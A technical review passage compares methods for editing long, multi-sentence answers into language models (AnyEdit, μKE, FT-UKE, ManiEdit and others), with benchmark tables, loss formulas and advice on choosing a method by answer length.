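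Weak baselines may explain part of the gap. *AnyEdit* reports a ROUGE-L of 23.7 for ROME on the same benchmark and model, which is no better than no edit, whereas Xiong and colleagues got 45.2 with EasyEdit's settings. According to *μKE*, earlier work on long answers applied locate-and-edit methods at the last token of the prompt. That position suits UnKE but not ROME. When Deng and colleagues moved the edit from the subject to the end of the question, accuracy on short facts fell from 77.9% to 44.1% for ROME and from 74.8% to 37.6% for MEMIT.

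### A vector for each chunk

AnyEdit divides the answer and gives each part its own vector.

1. Split the new answer into chunks, either at sentence boundaries or every so many tokens (40 for Llama-3-8B in the usual settings).
2. Give the model the question and fit a vector at its last token to the first chunk.
3. Add the first chunk to the text, keep its vector in place, and fit a second vector at the chunk's last token to the next chunk.
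4. Continue to the end of the answer, then write all the vectors into the weights together.

The justification uses mutual information, written I(X; Y), which measures how much knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y. With the answer Y divided into K chunks and hₖ as the edited state just before chunk k, the chain rule gives

I(X; Y | h₁ … h_K) = Σₖ I(X; Yₖ | Y₁ … Yₖ₋₁, h₁ … h_K).

*AnyEdit* then reduces each term to I(X, Y₁ … Yₖ₋₁; Yₖ | hₖ), which contains only one edited state. It can drop the later states because a left-to-right model never uses them to generate earlier text. It drops the earlier states by assuming that they add no information once the text of the earlier chunks is given. If that assumption holds, an editor can fit each vector to its own chunk independently of the other vectors.

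The chain rule holds, but the assumption about earlier states is doubtful because later chunks can still attend to those states.

The procedure works well when the question has its original wording. On UnKEBench with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, *AnyEdit* reports a ROUGE-L of 93.0, compared with 30.5 for MEMIT. This version changes only MLP weights, using a least-squares formula. It does about as well as UnKE, which keeps one vector but trains a whole layer, so either using several vectors or training a whole layer seems to be enough to fix most of MEMIT's problem. AnyEdit*, which does both, reached 99.7.

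*AnyEdit* also introduced EditEverything, a benchmark of mathematics, code, chemistry, biology, news and poetry with answers of up to 458 tokens. The largest gains in ROUGE-L over earlier methods were about 61% on code and 52% on news. The code problems come from MBPP, which includes test cases, so researchers could have run the edited model's programs instead of comparing their wording.

The results for paraphrased questions are less certain. For AnyEdit* in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the original paper reports a ROUGE-L of 82.6, but *μKE* measured 51.0 and Xiong and colleagues measured 51.3. Because the two later results agree so closely, the original figure is probably too high. The reruns were also lower in Llama, at about 77.5 instead of 85.8.

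### Fitting early vectors to later text

*μKE* (for Matryoshka Unstructured Knowledge Editing) keeps AnyEdit's chunks and order but fits each vector to all the text that follows. The name refers to Russian dolls, because the stretches of text are nested. In an answer of three chunks, the loss for the first vector covers chunk 1, then chunks 1 and 2 together, then all three. In general, the loss for vector i is

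L(δᵢ) = −1/(N − i + 1) × Σⱼ λᵢⱼ log P(Yᵢ … Yⱼ | X, Y₁ … Yᵢ₋₁),

where N is the number of chunks and j runs from i to N. If all the weights λ were 1, the first chunk would count three times in this example, the second twice and the third once. This priority makes sense because the second and third chunks still have vectors of their own to come.

The method adapts the weights to each text, giving more weight to longer stretches that pull the vector in a different direction from the first chunk. Fitting all the vectors at once is simpler but worked less well, possibly because the search then has too many numbers to adjust.

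On UnKEBench with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, μKE scored 90.2 on BLEU, compared with AnyEdit's 77.9, but the gap on ROUGE-L was much smaller (91.8 against 90.4). On paraphrased questions, μKE scored higher than AnyEdit on BLEU (76.7 against 66.3) but lower on ROUGE-L (77.6 against 80.5), so its advantage depends on the metric. When both methods train a whole layer, their results on the original questions are within 0.3 points of each other on all three metrics, which leaves little room for improvement on this test.

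### Fine-tuning one matrix

Fine-tuning did poorly on long answers in earlier comparisons. In the AnyEdit paper, a fine-tuning method called FT-L scored 11.4 on ROUGE-L, below the unedited model. Xiong and colleagues found that the main cause was its loss, which covered only the final prediction token. When they computed the loss on every token of the answer and changed nothing else, ROUGE-L on the CounterFact part of AKEW rose from 12.2 to 100.0.

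Their best recipe, FT-UKE, trains the second MLP matrix of a single layer, the kind of matrix ROME changes. It uses no value vectors. The prompt is in the chat format people will use with the model, which improved the results in every configuration. The table gives their ROUGE-L scores after single UnKEBench edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the change in accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. AnyEdit here is the version that trains a whole layer.

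| Method | Original question | Paraphrase | Unrelated answers kept | MMLU change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 23.7 | 23.5 | 100.0 | – |
| ROME | 45.2 | 42.4 | 47.9 | −0.5 |
| MEMIT | 29.8 | 28.5 | 60.4 | −0.2 |
| UnKE | 93.3 | 79.3 | 53.9 | −0.9 |
| AnyEdit | 99.5 | 77.6 | 60.2 | −1.6 |
| FT-UKE | 100.0 | 97.1 | 50.0 | −0.2 |

The third column compares the model's answers before and after the edit on other subjects, including related passages, random passages and short facts. FT-UKE scores better than AnyEdit on paraphrases but changes these other answers more. A low score in this column does not prove that the model has lost information, since it may give the same information in other words. MMLU can miss damage, because the model can still pick the right option after its longer answers have changed. Researchers would have to check the facts in the changed answers to know how much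 damage a single edit does.

On AKEW, the edits depend more on the wording of the original question. AnyEdit's ROUGE-L falls from 100.0 on the original question to 43.3 on the paraphrase, and FT-UKE's falls from 100.0 to 65.5. Some of the fall comes from the paraphrases themselves, because the unedited model's score also drops, from 15.7 to 5.5.

Splitting the answer also makes editing slower. On UnKEBench, AnyEdit's chunks raised the average time per edit from 16.4 to 21.1 seconds with MEMIT and from 22.9 to 28.3 seconds with UnKE. An answer of 458 tokens needs 12 vectors at 40 tokens per chunk. More chunks also mean more places where the model's recitation can depart from the answer, because if the model changes a few words near the end of one chunk, the state there may no longer match the one the next vector depends on.

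When Xiong and colleagues installed up to 100 texts at once, every method got worse. FT-UKE declined most slowly, and UnKE overtook AnyEdit at 50 texts. A version of LoRA that had done well on single texts almost stopped working at 100.

### Hundreds of texts, one after another

Edits in practice usually arrive over time, and each can damage the ones before it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiEdit*, a different team from the two led by a Liu in earlier sections, designed a method for this case. It processes each text in four steps:

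1. Find the tokens in the text whose keys are most unusual, and end the chunks there.
2. Fit a vector for each chunk in order, as in AnyEdit.
3. Write the vectors into one MLP matrix with an update that avoids the keys of earlier texts.
4. Add the new keys to the protected set.

How unusual a key is, measured by kᵀC⁻¹k, also determines how close MEMIT gets to its target value. The larger this measure is, the smaller the weight change needed for a given change in the output. AnyEdit's fixed chunks don't depend on this measure. AnyEdit++, a 2026 follow-up that Liu and colleagues include in their comparison, puts the chunk boundaries where the text is most surprising to the model, which is a different measure from kᵀC⁻¹k.

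For the update Δ in step 3, ManiEdit minimises

‖(W + ΔP)K − V‖² + λ‖ΔC^(1/2)‖²,

where K contains the new keys, V contains their values, and P removes the directions that earlier keys occupy. Without P, this would be MEMIT's objective. The protection is only partial, because the method adds Δ to the weights, not ΔP. In a test with 500 texts, it still reduced the typical interference of a new update with earlier keys by a factor of about 30.

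The next table gives ROUGE-L scores after 500 UnKEBench edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. MOSE multiplies the weights by an orthogonal matrix instead of adding to them. GRACE applies an edit only when a question closely matches one it has stored.

| Method | Original question | Paraphrase | Sub-questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 16.9 | 16.7 | 16.4 |
| UnKE | 8.1 | 10.6 | 6.4 |
| AnyEdit | 15.9 | 15.5 | 15.3 |
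| AnyEdit++ | 13.2 | 13.2 | – |
| FT-UKE | 21.3 | 20.4 | – |
| MOSE | 31.7 | 30.9 | 27.4 |
| GRACE | 37.1 | 28.0 | 24.6 |
| ManiEdit | 39.4 | 38.1 | 32.0 |

Models edited with UnKE or AnyEdit recite a single text almost perfectly, but here both methods score below the 25.9 that the *AnyEdit* paper reports for the unedited model. ManiEdit scores highest, at 39.4, but several methods score above 90 on single texts. FT-UKE's score may be too low, because Liu and colleagues trained the model's last layer for 10 steps, whereas Xiong and colleagues used 25 steps and recommend training a single middle layer.

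On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ManiEdit scored 37.3 after 500 edits and 35.0 after 1,000, while MOSE fell from 31.8 to 20.6. Protecting earlier edits matters most in this model. When Liu and colleagues replaced the exclusion of earlier keys with an ordinary penalty, the score after 500 edits dropped from 37.3 to 6.4. The choice of chunk boundaries contributed less, about four points on average across models and datasets.

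ManiEdit also keeps the model usable. After 500 edits, Qwen's MMLU accuracy had fallen from 70.4% to 64.9%, whereas AnyEdit reduced it to 9.5% after 100. The 5.5-point loss is larger than the paper's claim of "near-original" abilities suggests. The method can also protect only a limited number of directions. The 500 texts used 1,427 keys in a space of 18,944 dimensions, so at that rate the protected keys could fill the space after about 6,600 texts, and the results would probably suffer well before then.

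### Reciting a text and using its facts

A high score on the original question shows that the model can reproduce a text when given the right cue. The model may still be unable to answer a question about a single fact in that text, such as the year a bridge opened. UnKEBench's sub-questions test recall of such facts, and the evidence from them is mixed.

The sub-question results don't include an unedited model. GRACE is a rough substitute, because sub-questions seldom match the question it has stored. In Qwen, ManiEdit scores 32.0 on UnKEBench's sub-questions and GRACE scores 24.6, so the edited texts seem to help with details. In Llama, however, ManiEdit scores 32.7 on the sub-questions in the MQuAKE part of AKEW, and GRACE scores 40.0. There the edits probably made answers to detailed questions worse, although they raised the score on paraphrases from 21.1 to 35.3.

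Questions that combine the new fact with another are harder still. In a test by Wu and colleagues with Mistral-7B, LoRA answered 8.2% of them correctly after training on triples and 5.1% after training on paragraphs. ROME scored 31.1% with a clean triple and 7.6% with triples from the paragraph. MeLLo, which breaks a question into parts and looks up the new facts for each, scored 34.5% with paragraphs. The test did not include any of the newer methods for long answers, so it is unknown how much better they would do.

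### Choosing a method by answer length

Whether the user needs the text itself or only a fact in it matters more than the text's length. If a paragraph differs from the model's stored knowledge in one detail, editing that detail is much more reliable than editing the whole paragraph. AKEW reports that ROME and MEMIT succeeded on more than 99% of CounterFact facts in GPT-J when they received each fact as one clean triple.

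- **One to four tokens:** ROME or MEMIT is a reasonable choice for a single fact in a recent left-to-right model. Check that the model writes the complete answer.
- **Five to about 30 tokens:** No study has mapped this range well. MEMIT may work, but compare it with fine-tuning on the same answer before relying on it.
- **A paragraph or a piece of code:** Fine-tune one MLP matrix on the complete answer, in the chat format, and test it on paraphrases and on other subjects. AnyEdit* or μKE is an alternative if keeping unrelated answers unchanged matters more than paraphrases. Run any code that the edited model writes.
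- **Hundreds of texts over time:** Keep the texts outside the model and retrieve them when needed. If they have to be in the weights, ManiEdit has the best results so far, but expect approximate answers.

Whatever the answer's length, the first alternative to try is supplying the text in the prompt. With GPT-J, Wu and colleagues got 74.2% by putting a paragraph in the prompt and 17.9% by training on the same paragraph with LoRA. With Mistral-7B on WikiUpdate, prompting gave 92.3% when the prompt contained the right paragraph and 73.2% when the system had to find that paragraph among all the others. This approach leaves the weights unchanged, but it makes every prompt longer, depends on retrieving the right paragraph, and requires someone to keep the collection up to date.

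The comparison may be unfair to fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues trained a model on the paragraphs and then asked it about one fact, whereas FT-UKE trains the model to answer a question with the paragraph. Neither Xiong and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested putting the paragraph in the prompt. Anyone choosing between fine-tuning and prompting can ask the same sub-questions of a fine-tuned model and of the original model with the text in its prompt.
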